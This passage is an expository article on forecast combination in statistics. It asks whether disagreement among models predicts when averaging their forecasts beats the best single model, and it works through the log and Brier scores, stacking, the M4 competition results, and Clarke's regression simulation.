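# Does diversity among models predict when averaging their forecasts helps?

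## Forecast averaging and the claim that it helps most when models differ

Forecast averaging, or forecast combination, means blending several forecasts of the same thing into one. The idea goes back at least to 1906, when Francis Galton examined 787 guesses at the weight of an ox and found that their average nearly matched the true weight. A 1969 paper by Bates and Granger turned it into a research field. According to *Forecast combinations*, a review of the fifty years since then by Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), nearly 14% of the forecasting papers published in 2021 dealt with combination.

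The alternative to averaging is selection, which means comparing the candidate models and keeping only the one that looks best. Selection is simpler and leaves a single model that people can interpret. But nobody knows the true process that generates the outcomes, so the choice may be wrong. Averaging hedges against a wrong choice and can use information that only some of the models contain.

Forecasters have a rule of thumb that averaging helps most when the models differ from one another. If one model guesses too high and another too low, their errors cancel, whereas two copies of the same model make the same error, so averaging them doesn't reduce it. Whether the rule is true depends on what "differ" and "helps" mean, and both are hard to define.

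### Point forecasts, predictive distributions and the log score

A point forecast is a single number, such as 8 millimetres of rain tomorrow. A predictive distribution assigns a probability to every possible outcome. If it comes from a Bayesian model fitted to data, statisticians call it a posterior prediction.

Averaging affects point forecasts and probabilistic forecasts differently. Suppose one model centres its forecast on 4 millimetres and another on 12, each with a standard deviation of 1. The average of the point forecasts is 8. The average of the distributions also has a mean of 8, but it has peaks at 4 and 12, almost no probability near 8, and a standard deviation of about 4.1. The averaged distribution gets wider as the models' forecasts move further apart. Wang and colleagues therefore warn that seeking out diverse models can harm a probabilistic forecast while helping a point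 forecast, and they describe diversity as less well understood for probabilistic forecasts than for point forecasts.

In a simple example, two models forecast whether it will rain on a certain kind of spring day. Model A always gives an 80% chance of rain and model B always gives 40%. It rains on 75% of such days, which neither modeller knows.

These forecasts can be graded by their log score, which is the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what happened. Higher is better, and zero is perfect. If it rains, A scores ln 0.8 = −0.223 and B scores ln 0.4 = −0.916. The expected log score, abbreviated "elpd" in the statistical literature, is the average score over outcomes from the true process. For A it is 0.75 × ln 0.8 + 0.25 × ln 0.2 = −0.570.

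No forecast has a higher expected log score than the true probabilities themselves, here −0.562. The shortfall from that ceiling is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the expected log-score loss from forecasting with a distribution $q$ when outcomes follow $p$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

KL divergence is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. The divergence from the true process is 0.007 nats for A and 0.253 for B. Between the two models, it is 0.335 nats if outcomes follow A's probabilities and 0.382 if they follow B's. Because of this asymmetry, KL divergence is not quite a distance in the everyday sense.

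The usual way to average predictive distributions is the linear pool, a weighted arithmetic average:

$$p(y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,p_k(y),\qquad w_k\ge 0,\quad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k=1$$

With equal weights, A and B pool to a 60% chance of rain.

| Forecast | Chance of rain | Log score if it rains | Log score if dry | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | −0.223 | −1.609 | −0.570 |
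| Model B | 40% | −0.916 | −0.511 | −0.815 |
| Equal weights | 60% | −0.511 | −0.916 | −0.612 |
| Weight 7/8 on A, 1/8 on B | 75% | −0.288 | −1.386 | −0.562 |

### Better than what?

Whether averaging helped here depends on the comparison. The equal-weight pool has an expected score of −0.612, which is 0.080 nats better than the two members' mean of −0.692. But it is 0.042 nats worse than model A, the better member, which has an expected score of −0.570.

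An averaged forecast never has a worse log score than its members have on average, provided both averages use the same weights. This is because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. *Efficient pooling of predictions via kernel embeddings* (2024) notes the same guarantee for a few other popular scoring rules.

For some scores, the gain from averaging can be calculated before the outcome is known. One is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome coded as 1 or 0, where lower is better. Suppose two equally weighted models put the chance of rain at 80% and 40%. If it rains, their scores average 0.20 and the pooled forecast scores 0.16. If it stays dry, their scores average 0.40 and the pooled forecast scores 0.36. The gain is 0.04 either way, which equals the squared gap between the two forecasts multiplied by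 both weights. Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, proves that for a family of scores that includes squared error, the gain over the average member equals the members' disagreement, measured as a distance between their forecasts. The log score is outside this family because its divergence is asymmetric. In the rain example, its gain is 0.059 if it rains and 0.144 if it stays dry.

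A theorem supports this rule of thumb, but Krüger writes that more disagreement is better for a *given* average performance of the members. Replacing a good member with a worse one that disagrees more with the rest raises disagreement but lowers average performance, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the averaged forecast will improve.

The gain over the best member is what matters to someone deciding whether to average or select, because they would otherwise use the best model they could find. It equals the gain over the average member only when all members are equally good. In that case, Krüger shows for the same family of scores that the best weights maximize expected disagreement. No equally simple result holds when members differ in quality.

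### Where the weights come from

Equal weights gave a lower expected score than model A alone. But with weights of 7/8 on A and 1/8 on B, the pooled forecast is 75%, which matches the true chance, and the expected score is 0.007 higher than A's.

The best possible weights never do worse in expectation than the best single model, because using model A alone is itself a weighted average, with weight one on A and zero on B. This holds whatever the models and the true process. Yao (2019), in *Bayesian Aggregation*, describes selection this way, as the special case with a single non-zero weight. If no combination beats A, the ideal weights select A. The guarantee covers only expected scores. On rainy days, which are three out of four, the 75% forecast scores slightly below A's 80%, but it makes up the difference on dry days.

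The catch is that finding the ideal weights takes knowledge of the true process. Stacking estimates them from data instead, by choosing the weights that would have scored best on observations held out from fitting. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, extended the method from point forecasts, where the usual criterion is squared error, to whole distributions. With the log score the formula is

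$$\hat{w}=\arg\max_{w}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,p_{k,-i}\Big)$$

under the same constraints on the weights as before. Here $p_{k,-i}$ is the probability, or density, that model $k$ gives to observation $i$ after the modeller has fitted it to all the other observations. Leaving $i$ out matters. Without that step the most flexible model would look best merely because it had already fitted the answers.

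If the past record holds 100 days with rain on 75 of them, stacking gives A a weight of 7/8, which is ideal. If it holds ten days with rain on only five, stacking gives A a weight of 1/4. The pooled chance of rain then drops to 50% and the expected score is −0.693, which is worse than equal weights and much worse than A alone. A ten-day record has five or fewer rainy days about 8% of the time. With five rainy days out of ten, selection does even worse than stacking because it picks B, whose expected score is −0.815.

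"The best member" can therefore mean either the model that really is best or the model that looks best on the data at hand. The guarantee about ideal weights concerns the first. *Error Reduction from Stacked Regressions* (Chen, Klusowski and Tan, 2023) proves a result about the second. The result covers nested regressions, each with at least three more dimensions than the last, and a variant of stacking whose weights may sum to less than one. The stacked forecast has strictly lower expected squared error than the single model that a standard selection criterion picks. The improvement comes from shrinkage, which pulls noisy estimates towards zero, rather than from cancelling errors between unlike models, and it is larger when the signal is weak. So averaging can beat selection for reasons that have little to do with diversity.

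Bayesian model averaging instead gives each model a weight equal to the posterior probability that it is the true one. Suppose A and B start with equal probability. After 100 days with 75 rainy ones, the odds in favour of A are about 45 billion to one, so the average is almost identical to model A's forecast, while stacking still gives B a weight of 1/8. Neither model is true in this example, and the method works poorly in such cases. Yao and colleagues explain in the 2017 paper that if the true process is not among the candidates, Bayesian model averaging selects the one model closest to it in KL divergence as data accumulate.

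Equal weights often beat more elaborate weighting schemes, a result forecasters call the forecast combination puzzle. The usual explanation is estimation error. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) reports work showing that an estimated "optimal" weight can land further from the true optimum than an equal weight does. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) disputes how much of the puzzle this explains, arguing that the noise from fitting the member models can easily outweigh the differences that come from the weights. Although the explanation is still disputed, the practical advice for small samples is settled, and Wang and colleagues recommend equal weights or a similarly simple scheme when historical data are limited.

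Equal weights protect against badly estimated weights, but they don't guarantee that the average will do at least as well as its best member. An equal-weight average can do much worse than that member, as it did with A and B, and a poor enough member will worsen almost any equal-weight average.

### Where the claim comes from

The statistician Leo Breiman made stacking a working method for regression in 1996. According to Chen and colleagues, the stacked model in his experiments consistently had a lower squared error than the single model with the best cross-validation score. Breiman also remarked that the biggest gains come from stacking dissimilar functions. This was an observation from practice, and he acknowledged that nobody had yet formally shown stacking to be optimal in any sense.

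Clarke (2003), in *Comparing Bayes Model Averaging and Stacking*, repeats the remark twice, first cautiously ("if this claim is substantially true") and later as consistent with Clarke's own simulated regressions. Clarke then advises choosing candidate models that lie as far apart as possible while still covering the same ground. Clarke also stresses that the examples are narrow, a caveat that others tend to omit when citing the article in support of diversity.

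Later versions of the claim keep the word "dissimilar" but change its meaning. Yao writes that averaging is more likely to be useful when candidate models are more dissimilar, and explains that this means different models do better or worse on different subsets of the data. This is different from making different predictions, because two models can disagree every day while the same one is always more accurate.

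Yao, Pirš and colleagues (2021) examined the basis for the claim in *Bayesian hierarchical stacking*. Citing Breiman and Clarke, they said they knew of no rigorous theory that connects the models' "diversity" to how well stacking works. They added that measuring the models' closeness by some divergence between their posterior predictions is tempting but "irrelevant to the true data generating process."

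The rain example illustrates the objection. The divergences between A and B, 0.335 and 0.382 nats, depend only on the forecasts of 80% and 40%, not on the true probability of 75%. Yao and colleagues proposed a measure that does depend on the true process. It is built from each model's winning region, the set of inputs and outcomes on which that model gives a higher predictive density than every other model.

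It is less clear how much the objection proves. A quantity can track the gain from averaging without depending on the true process. Under the Brier score, for example, an identity links disagreement to the gain over the average member. The 2021 paper is about stacking, the log score and the gain over the best member, where no such identity is available. Its statement that "we know of no theory" describes the literature in 2021 and does not show that the rule fails.

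Forecasters still consider diversity important. *Bayesian Forecast Combination with Predictive Priors via Particle Filtering* (2025) cites it as an essential factor behind successful combinations in the M4 competition, a contest on 100,000 time series. The paper observes that much of the literature either just mentions diversity or analyses it qualitatively after the forecasts are combined, and it instead builds diversity into the weights. It presents its measure's independence from past outcomes as a strength, because the measure still works when historical data are scarce. The 2021 paper criticizes divergence measures for this same property.

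Both sides describe the same quantity, and worked examples and real forecasts can test their disagreement. When models differ more, by a measure anyone can compute before the outcome is known, does averaging their forecasts gain more over the best model, or only over the models' average performance?

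## Point forecasts in the M4 competition: how disagreement lowers error

When point forecasts are scored by squared error, the combined forecast's gain over the average member exactly equals the members' disagreement, by Krüger's theorem. Its gain over the best member also depends on how much the members differ in accuracy, which can't be seen from the forecasts alone.

### The identity for squared error

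Suppose one model forecasts 4 millimetres of rain and another forecasts 12. If 7 millimetres fall, the squared errors are 9 and 25, with a mean of 17, and the averaged forecast of 8 has a squared error of 1. If 20 millimetres fall, the squared errors are 256 and 64, with a mean of 160, and the averaged forecast has a squared error of 144. In both cases, averaging the forecasts gives a squared error 16 lower than the mean. This gain equals a quarter of the squared difference between the two forecasts, so a forecaster can calculate it before the rain falls.

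To see why, call the forecasts $f_1$ and $f_2$, the outcome $y$, and the errors $e_1=f_1-y$ and $e_2=f_2-y$. The averaged forecast's error is the average of the two errors. Subtracting its square from the mean of the members' squared errors leaves

$$\frac{e_1^2+e_2^2}{2}-\left(\frac{e_1+e_2}{2}\right)^2=\frac{(e_1-e_2)^2}{4}=\frac{(f_1-f_2)^2}{4}$$

Both errors contain the outcome, so it cancels in the subtraction. With any number of members, and weights $w_i$ that sum to one, the averaged forecast $\bar f$ satisfies

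$$(\bar f-y)^2=\sum_i w_i\,(f_i-y)^2-\sum_i w_i\,(f_i-\bar f)^2$$

The averaged forecast's squared error equals the members' mean squared error minus their spread around the average. Machine-learning researchers call this the ambiguity decomposition. *Forecast with Forecasts* (Kang, Cao and colleagues, 2020) credits it to a 1994 paper by Krogh and Vedelsby and rewrites the spread as a sum over pairs of members, where each pair contributes its squared difference times the product of its two weights. With two members weighted one half each, that product is the one quarter that appeared in the rain example. The same identity holds for the Brier score, and a looser version holds for the log score.

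Kang and colleagues conclude that more diversity in the pool leads to better accuracy. This is true under Krüger's condition that the members' mean error stays the same. In the rain example, where the models forecast 4 and 12 millimetres, the gain over the average member was 16 on both days. But the averaged forecast was more accurate than both models when 7 millimetres fell, and less accurate than the model that had forecast 12 when 20 fell. It is more accurate than both only if the rainfall is between 6 and 10 millimetres.

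### What it takes to beat the best member

Over many days, let $a$ be the better model's mean squared error, $b$ the worse model's, and $D$ the expected squared difference between their forecasts. By the identity, the equal-weight average has a mean squared error of $(a+b)/2-D/4$. This is lower than $a$ only if

$$D>2(b-a)$$

Let $D$ be the mean squared difference between two models' forecasts. If the models have mean squared errors of 4 and 6, the average of their forecasts beats the better model only when $D$ exceeds 4, twice the gap between their errors. If $D$ is 3, the average has an error of 5 − 0.75 = 4.25, which is lower than the models' mean error of 5 but higher than the better model's 4. If $D$ is 8, the average has an error of 5 − 2 = 3, which is lower than either model's error.

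A forecaster can compute $D$, one side of this inequality, from the forecasts alone, even for models that have never been tested against outcomes. Estimating the other side, $b-a$, requires data on the models' past accuracy.

The inequality also shows how the rule of thumb can mislead someone choosing a partner for a model. Say the model has an error of 4. One possible partner has an error of 6 and a $D$ of 8, which gives the average of 3 above. Another has an error of 14 and a $D$ of 16. The second partner disagrees twice as much, yet the average has an error of 9 − 4 = 5, worse than the original model's 4. A bad model tends to disagree with a good one simply because its errors are large. If the errors of two models are unrelated, $D$ is $a+b$, so it grows with the worse model's error. Averaging then beats the better model only if the worse one's mean squared error is less than three times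 the better one's.

Disagreement can't make an equal-weight average of two models more accurate than the better one if the worse model's mean squared error is more than nine times as large. The worse model's typical miss is then more than three times the better one's, so even if the two always missed in opposite directions, their average would typically miss by more than the better model does.

### Errors that fall on the same side

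In their 1969 paper, Bates and Granger worked with the correlation between the members' errors instead of the difference between their forecasts. The two are interchangeable once the members' accuracy is given. Let $\rho$ be the mean product of the two errors divided by $\sqrt{ab}$, which is the ordinary correlation when neither model is biased. Then

$$D=a+b-2\rho\sqrt{ab}$$

and the equal-weight average beats the better model if

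$$\rho<\frac{3a-b}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

If two models have mean squared errors of 4 and 6, their equal-weight average has a lower error than the better model when the correlation between their errors is below 0.61. If the models are equally accurate, averaging lowers the error at any correlation below 1.

Bates and Granger also derived the weights that minimise the expected squared error. With $c$ for the mean product of the errors, the better model's weight is

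$$w=\frac{b-c}{a+b-2c}$$

and the other model gets the rest. Here is what happens to the pair with errors of 4 and 6:

| Expected squared difference $D$ | Error correlation | Error with equal weights | Ideal weight on the better model | Error with ideal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.82 | 4.50 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 4.25 | 5/6 | 3.92 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 4.00 | 3/4 | 3.75 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 3.00 | 5/8 | 2.88 |

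With ideal weights, $D$ only has to exceed the gap, not twice the gap. When $D$ is smaller than the gap, the formula gives the better model a weight above one and the worse model a negative weight. Such weights can lower error in theory, but many weighting schemes, including stacking, don't allow them.

Bates and Granger's example combined two sets of monthly forecasts of airline passenger miles for 1953. One came from exponential smoothing, which averages past values with more weight on recent ones, and the other from a Box–Jenkins model, which predicts from past values and past errors. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026) reprints the twelve pairs of errors. The mean squared errors are 196 for exponential smoothing, 188 for Box–Jenkins and 150 for their equal-weight average.

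These errors give a mean squared difference between the two forecasts of about 168. A quarter of that, 42, is how far the average forecast's mean squared error falls below the two models' mean of 192. The average would have beaten the better model as long as the mean squared difference exceeded 17. The correlation between the errors is about 0.56, and the two methods missed on opposite sides in five of the twelve months. Most of the benefit comes from the summer, with July and August supplying nearly three quarters of the year's squared differences. In July, one forecast was 24 too high and the other 10 too low. This is a small and seemingly lucky sample for a field to start from, but later work has supported the main result.

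Averaging can't remove the part of the error that both models share. In March, the forecasts were too low by 18 and 24, so the average was too low by 21. Liu and Vasnev noticed that the averaged forecast's errors tend to persist from one month to the next, with a correlation of about 54%. They added half of each month's error to the next month's forecast, and the mean squared error fell by 31%, from 150 to 103. Averaging had lowered it by 20% relative to the better model.

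With more members, shared error matters even more. Käso (2020), in *About the theory of simple average forecast combinations*, writes the error variance of an equal-weight average of $N$ unbiased forecasts as

$$\sigma_N^2=\frac{1}{N}\,\overline{V}+\frac{N-1}{N}\,\overline{C}$$

where $\overline V$ is the average variance of the members' errors and $\overline C$ is the average covariance between them. With ten forecasts, the members' own variances make up 10% of the weight in this formula and the covariances 90%. Adding still more forecasts barely helps unless their errors are less correlated than those already in the pool.

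Käso also gives a condition for beating the best member. Let $r$ be the best member's error variance divided by the worst member's. In practically all cases, the average is at least as good as every member if the average error correlation is no higher than $(Nr-1)/(N-1)$. For ten forecasts, this threshold is 0.89 when $r$ is 0.9, but only 0.44 when $r$ is 0.5. The condition is stricter than it needs to be, since it treats every member as if it were the worst. Käso's looser version, which should be enough most of the time, raises the threshold for $r = 0.5$ to 0.63. In both versions, it matters a lot how similar the members are in accuracy. Käso thinks this similarity is the main reason equal-weight averages so often beat their best member in published comparisons, even though the members' errors are usually highly correlated.

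### Economists who differ in theory and technique

So far "different" has meant different numbers. Forecasters usually use the word more loosely, to mean different data, methods or theories, and hope that different numbers will follow. Batchelor and Dua (1995), in *Forecaster Diversity and the Benefits of Combining Forecasts*, tested this on US economists. The study, which Armstrong (2001) describes in *Combining Forecasts*, covered 22 economists whose predictions appeared in the newsletter Blue Chip Economic Indicators. They forecast real gross national product, inflation, corporate profits and unemployment 6, 12 and 18 months ahead.

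Averaging the forecasts of two economists lowered the mean squared error by 9.2% on average, and averaging ten lowered it by 16.4%. Under Käso's formula, both figures imply that the average covariance between the economists' errors was about 82% of their average variance. At that ratio, averaging all 22 would lower the error by 17% to 18%, which fits Armstrong's remark that ten economists achieved nearly all the gains.

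The assumptions the economists reported were 43% Keynesian, 20% monetarist and 12% supply-side, and their reported methods were 48% judgment, 28% econometric modelling and 24% time-series analysis. Batchelor and Dua found that averaging forecasts from economists with different assumptions reduced the error more than averaging forecasts from economists with similar ones. Combining different methods also helped, but less. Armstrong suggests that the effect was smaller because many of the economists used more than one method, so the labels didn't separate them cleanly.

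Armstrong cites a similar result from Lobo and Nair, who studied quarterly earnings forecasts for 96 firms. Averaging two sets of analysts' forecasts cut the percentage error by 0.6%, and averaging two statistical extrapolations cut it by 2.1%. Averaging an analyst's forecast with an extrapolation cut it by 5.2%.

Both results support the rule of thumb, but they compare the averaged forecast with the typical member, not the best one. In Armstrong's summary of 30 comparisons, which uses the same baseline, equal-weight averages reduced error by 12.5% on average, with a range of 3% to 24%. Armstrong says that greater differences in data and methods should bring greater improvement "over the average of the individual forecasts". Under squared error that improvement can't be negative, so these studies can only show how large it is. Batchelor and Dua pointed out that the expected error of a combination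 is necessarily lower than an individual's, and they preferred to measure the probability that combining would reduce the error variance.

An average can beat its most accurate component. In a study by Weinberg of attendance at 15 performing-arts events, which Armstrong also reports, an econometric model was off by 31.2%, the events' managers by 34.8%, and the average of the two by 28.9%. The two sources were similarly accurate, which makes the better one easier to beat. The managers had already used the model's forecasts in making their own, so their judgment seems to have added something the model lacked. But Armstrong says that an average beats its most accurate component sometimes, under ideal conditions.

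### Weights from disagreement in the M4 competition

The M4 competition, which the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis and colleagues ran in 2018, offers a far larger test. Its 100,000 series came from fields such as demographics, finance and industry, and ranged from yearly series with as few as 13 observations to hourly series with several hundred. *The M4 Competition* reports that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations, mostly of statistical approaches. The second-placed entry, FFORMA, was a weighted average of several methods' forecasts. A machine-learning model set the weights for each series using 42 features of its history, such as the strength of its trend.

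Kang and colleagues replaced those 42 features with measurements of how much the methods disagree. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Set aside the last stretch of each series and use eight standard methods to forecast it from the rest. The methods range from Box–Jenkins models to the naïve forecast, which repeats the last value.
2. Compute the squared difference between every pair of methods over that stretch. Eight methods make 28 pairs. Because the authors also wanted prediction intervals, they did this for the upper and lower ends of each method's interval, which gives 56 numbers.
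3. Divide each number by the total over all pairs, so that series in different units are comparable.
4. Train XGBoost, a learning algorithm that adds up many small decision trees, to turn the 56 numbers into eight positive weights that sum to one. The training target is the methods' actual errors on the stretch that was set aside.

The weights for a new series then depend only on how the eight forecasts differ, so computing them requires no outcomes beyond those the eight methods use.

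The accuracy measure is the mean absolute scaled error, which is a forecast's average absolute error divided by that of a naïve forecast on the series' own past, so lower is better. The last row of the table comes from a separate test on 955 series of monthly product sales from a North American food manufacturer.

| Series | Equal weights | FFORMA | Weights from disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All M4 series | 1.904 | 1.559 | 1.548 |
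| Yearly | 3.691 | 3.084 | 3.067 |
| Monthly | 0.981 | 0.898 | 0.892 |
| Weekly | 6.383 | 2.231 | 2.274 |
| Hourly | 3.332 | 0.882 | 0.854 |
| Food products | 0.956 | 0.960 | 0.937 |

The disagreement-based weights beat equal weights by about 19% overall. They did as well as FFORMA, with no statistically significant difference between the two, even though the method ignores trend, seasonality and all other features of the history when it sets the weights. The margin over equal weights is 74% on hourly series, 9% on monthly series and 2% on the food products. The largest margins probably reflect one or two terrible methods in the pool, since equal weights give those the same share as good ones. Kang and colleagues concede that they had access to the outcomes, which the original entrants didn't, so they can't claim that their method would have beaten FFORMA in the contest itself.

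This result is weaker evidence than it seems that more disagreement means more gain. Step 3 divides out the total amount of disagreement on each series and leaves only its pattern, meaning which methods lie far from which. The training in step 4 minimises the weighted average of the individual members' errors, which corresponds to the first term of the identity. The training target omits the second term, the spread, which rewards disagreement. The algorithm therefore learns that certain patterns of disagreement go with certain methods being accurate, rather than learning to favour methods that disagree. For example, if the seasonal forecast lies far from the other seven, that may be a clue to whether the series has a seasonal cycle.

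The paper presents its weights as "amplifying the diversity of the pool", but the design is better described as using tens of thousands of past series to learn which patterns in the forecasts predict accuracy. This bears on the 2021 objection that a divergence between predictions is irrelevant to the true process. A difference between two forecasts doesn't by itself show which one is closer to the truth, but across many similar series with known outcomes, it can become a decent predictor of that. The accuracy comparison includes only combinations, so it doesn't show how much any of them gained over the best single method.

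Lichtendahl and Winkler (2020), in *Why do some combinations perform better than others?*, analyzed the M4 competition's best combination, which used nine methods. They dropped the methods with low accuracy and those whose errors were highly correlated with the others'. They combined the rest with a trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme forecasts before averaging. The new combination was almost as accurate as the original and easier to implement.

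Lichtendahl and Winkler's two screens match the two terms of the identity. One lowers the members' mean error, and the other removes members that add little spread. Trimming discards the forecasts that disagree most, which reduces the spread, so by the identity it can lower error only if those forecasts are bad enough. Lichtendahl and Winkler also found that trimming reduced the risk of a bad forecast. Even without screening, the trimmed mean of all nine methods was less risky than both the simple mean and the competition's best combination.

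The best M4 entries don't differ much from one another. According to *Correlation analysis of forecasting methods* (2020), the errors of the top ten are somewhat correlated, largely because many of these entries combine the same well-known techniques.

### Why estimated weights often lose to equal ones

The Bates–Granger formula for ideal weights needs the error variances and covariances of the individual forecasts, which forecasters have to estimate from past errors. Bates and Granger found that their estimated weights could do worse than equal weights, a problem later known as the forecast combination puzzle.

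Even in the best conditions, estimating the weights for $m$ forecasts from $T$ past periods raises the expected squared error by a fraction of about $(m-1)/T$, or 6% for seven forecasters and 100 quarters of data. The gain from better weights may be much smaller. In the airline example, the ideal weight on exponential smoothing was, with hindsight, 0.475, and using it would have lowered the mean squared error from 150.0 to 149.9. Estimating that one weight from twelve months of data would be expected to raise the error by about 8%.

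Six percent would be easy to recover in some problems, but in economics it often isn't. *Forecast Combination when Outcomes are Difficult to Predict* (Elliott, 2011) explains why. Part of every economic outcome is a surprise that no forecaster could have foreseen. The surprise adds the same error to every forecast, so the forecasts' errors are highly correlated. It doesn't affect the differences between the forecasts, and Elliott proves that it doesn't affect the ideal weights either. It adds the same amount to the error of every combination, so better weights reduce the error by a smaller proportion.

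In Elliott's simulation, three forecasters have individual errors with variances of 1, 5 and 5, on top of the common surprise. The ideal weights are 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125. When the surprise has a standard deviation of 1, equal weights have a mean squared error 26% higher than estimated weights. The gap falls to 2% at a standard deviation of 3, and at 4 equal weights have a slightly lower error. Changing the size of the surprise doesn't affect the ideal weights or how much the forecasters disagree. So someone combining forecasts can find strong evidence that the ideal weights are unequal and still gain nothing by using unequal weights.

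Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, asked how large the gains can be under realistic conditions. Using forecasts of US real GDP from the Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1968 to 2019, they compared equal weights with estimated weights for all 6,648 groups of three forecasters with more than 40 periods in common. Estimated weights necessarily perform better on the data used to estimate them, but on new data equal weights performed better in about half of the groups. The forecasters had similar error variances, and the errors of every pair were positively correlated.

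Elliott and Liao then drew random correlation patterns with those two properties, keeping only patterns whose ideal weights are not negative. In the great majority of these patterns, equal weights did less than 5% worse than the ideal weights. With seven forecasters and 100 past periods, nearly all the possible gains from ideal weights were smaller than the expected loss from estimating those weights. With 200 periods, or 50 years of quarterly data, about 90% still were.

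Their other result is that equal weights do worst when some forecasters make unrelated errors, while the rest nearly duplicate one another and add nothing to the first group. The ideal weights are then zero for the near-duplicates and equal for the others. This suggests trying every subset of forecasters and using the one whose equal-weight average did best in the past. The table shows simulated mean squared errors for eight forecasters in this worst-case pattern, with 100 past periods.

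| Forecasters worth keeping | Ideal weights | Equal weights on all eight | Estimated weights | Best past subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 | 1.500 | 1.735 | 1.614 | 1.530 |
| 5 of 8 | 1.200 | 1.304 | 1.293 | 1.263 |
| 7 of 8 | 1.143 | 1.156 | 1.230 | 1.214 |

Dropping forecasters is by far the best approach when most of the pool is redundant. When only one of the eight is redundant, averaging them all is better, because searching for the duplicate introduces error.

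Disagreement is a good guide in this setting. In the first row, the expected squared difference is 2 between the two forecasters worth keeping, 1 between either of them and a duplicate, and less than 1 between two duplicates. But Elliott and Liao assume that all the forecasters are equally accurate, so the gain over the average member equals the gain over the best member. Someone who used disagreement to prune a pool of unequally accurate forecasters could easily keep the bad ones.

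Estimated weights are sometimes more accurate than equal weights. When Elliott and Liao allowed patterns with negative ideal weights, the possible gains grew and often outweighed the error added by estimating the weights. With four forecasters, estimated weights had an error of 1.520 and equal weights 1.578. Winkler and Makridakis (1983), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, compared five ways of estimating weights and found that two of them beat the simple average. Armstrong reports a study of rainfall and river runoff in 11 regions where equal weights cut the error by 9.4% and weights from past accuracy cut it by 14.6%. Past accuracy seems to be a much poorer guide in economics. In a comparison of 12 US econometric services, also in Armstrong's review, accuracy rankings for 1971 were negatively related to those for 1972.

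## Three regression models tested against four different truths

Disagreement between two forecasts lowers the error of their average, but whether the average beats the better forecast also depends on the true process. Clarke's 2003 article opens with a small simulation that isolates this dependence by testing the same candidate models against four different true processes.

Each candidate is a linear regression, which forecasts an outcome by multiplying each explanatory variable by a coefficient and adding up the results. There are eleven variables, numbered 1 to 11, plus a constant. Model 123 uses variables 1, 2 and 3, model 456 uses 4, 5 and 6, and model 789 uses 7, 8 and 9. Clarke measures the distance between two models by counting the terms that only one of them contains. Every pair is six terms apart, so the models form an equilateral triangle.

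For each true process, Clarke generated data sets of 100 observations. Every true coefficient was 1, and the variables and noise were drawn from standard normal distributions. Clarke then either combined the three models, by Bayesian model averaging or stacking, or selected the one with the highest posterior probability.

The measure of success is low risk, where risk is the sum of the squared differences between the estimated and true coefficients, averaged over many simulated data sets. A variable that a model leaves out counts as having an estimated coefficient of zero. Because the variables are independent and have a variance of 1, risk is also the expected squared error of the forecasts on new cases, excluding unpredictable noise.

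| Truth | Variables in the true process | Bayesian model averaging | Stacking | Choosing one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 0.03 | 0.043 | 0.03 |
| B | 1, 2, 4, 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| C | 1, 2, 4, 10 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| D | 1, 2, 10, 11 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

Compared with choosing one model, stacking lowers the risk by a quarter under truth B and by a third under truth C, but raises it slightly under A and D. The models are six terms apart under all four truths, so this distance can't predict when stacking will help.

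The order of these numbers within a row is more trustworthy than their sizes. No model contains variable 10, which has a coefficient of 1 under C and D. Omitting it should by itself add 1 to the risk, yet every printed value under C and D is below 0.6, so the values must have been rescaled in some unstated way.

### Where the truth lies

Clarke attributes the differences mainly to where the true process lies relative to the list of models. Under A, model 123 is exactly right, and any weight on the others is a mistake. Under B, each model has at least one variable that the other two lack. Under C, models 123 and 456 both contribute something. Under D, variables 10 and 11 are outside the whole list, so they act as extra noise for every candidate, and model 123 already contains everything useful in the list.

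Suppose each model has enough data to learn its coefficients exactly, which are 1 for a variable in the true process and 0 for any other. The table gives the resulting mean squared errors, again without the noise, and the lowest error that a weighted average of the models could achieve with non-negative weights summing to one.

| Truth | Error of model 123 | Error of model 456 | Mean squared difference between their forecasts | Ideal weights on 123, 456, 789 | Error with ideal weights |
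|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.60 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 1.67 |
| D | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 2 |

Ideal weights beat model 123 only in the two cases where stacking helped. In the other two, the ideal weights put all the weight on model 123, so stacking can only add error from estimating the weights.

Comparing fitted forecasts is a less crude way to measure disagreement than counting terms, but it doesn't show when averaging helps here either. The forecasts of models 123 and 456 differ by the same amount, 3, under A, B and C, and the squared differences over all three pairs add up to 6 under both A and C. However, model 456 is worse than model 123 by 3 under A, which completely cancels the benefit of its disagreement, and by only 1 under C.

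This is the condition from the two-model case, where the squared difference has to exceed the gap in accuracy. Cui and Yang (2026), in *Non-nested least-squares model averaging*, extend it to lists of any length. Start from an average that is at least as good as the best single model, and shift a share $\eta$ of the weight to a new candidate. If the candidate's forecast differs from the average's by $d$ in mean square, and its error is higher by $g$, the error changes by

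$$-(d-g)\,\eta+d\,\eta^2$$

The term $d\,\eta^2$ is the error added by moving the forecast. The term $(d-g)\,\eta$ is the error removed, which depends on whether the move corrects the average's existing error or shifts the forecast in some other direction. If $d$ is greater than $g$, the best share is $(d-g)/2d$ and the error falls by $(d-g)^2/4d$. Under truth C, adding model 456 to model 123 gives a best share of 1/3 and a gain of 1/3. Under truth A, $d$ is the same but there is no gain.

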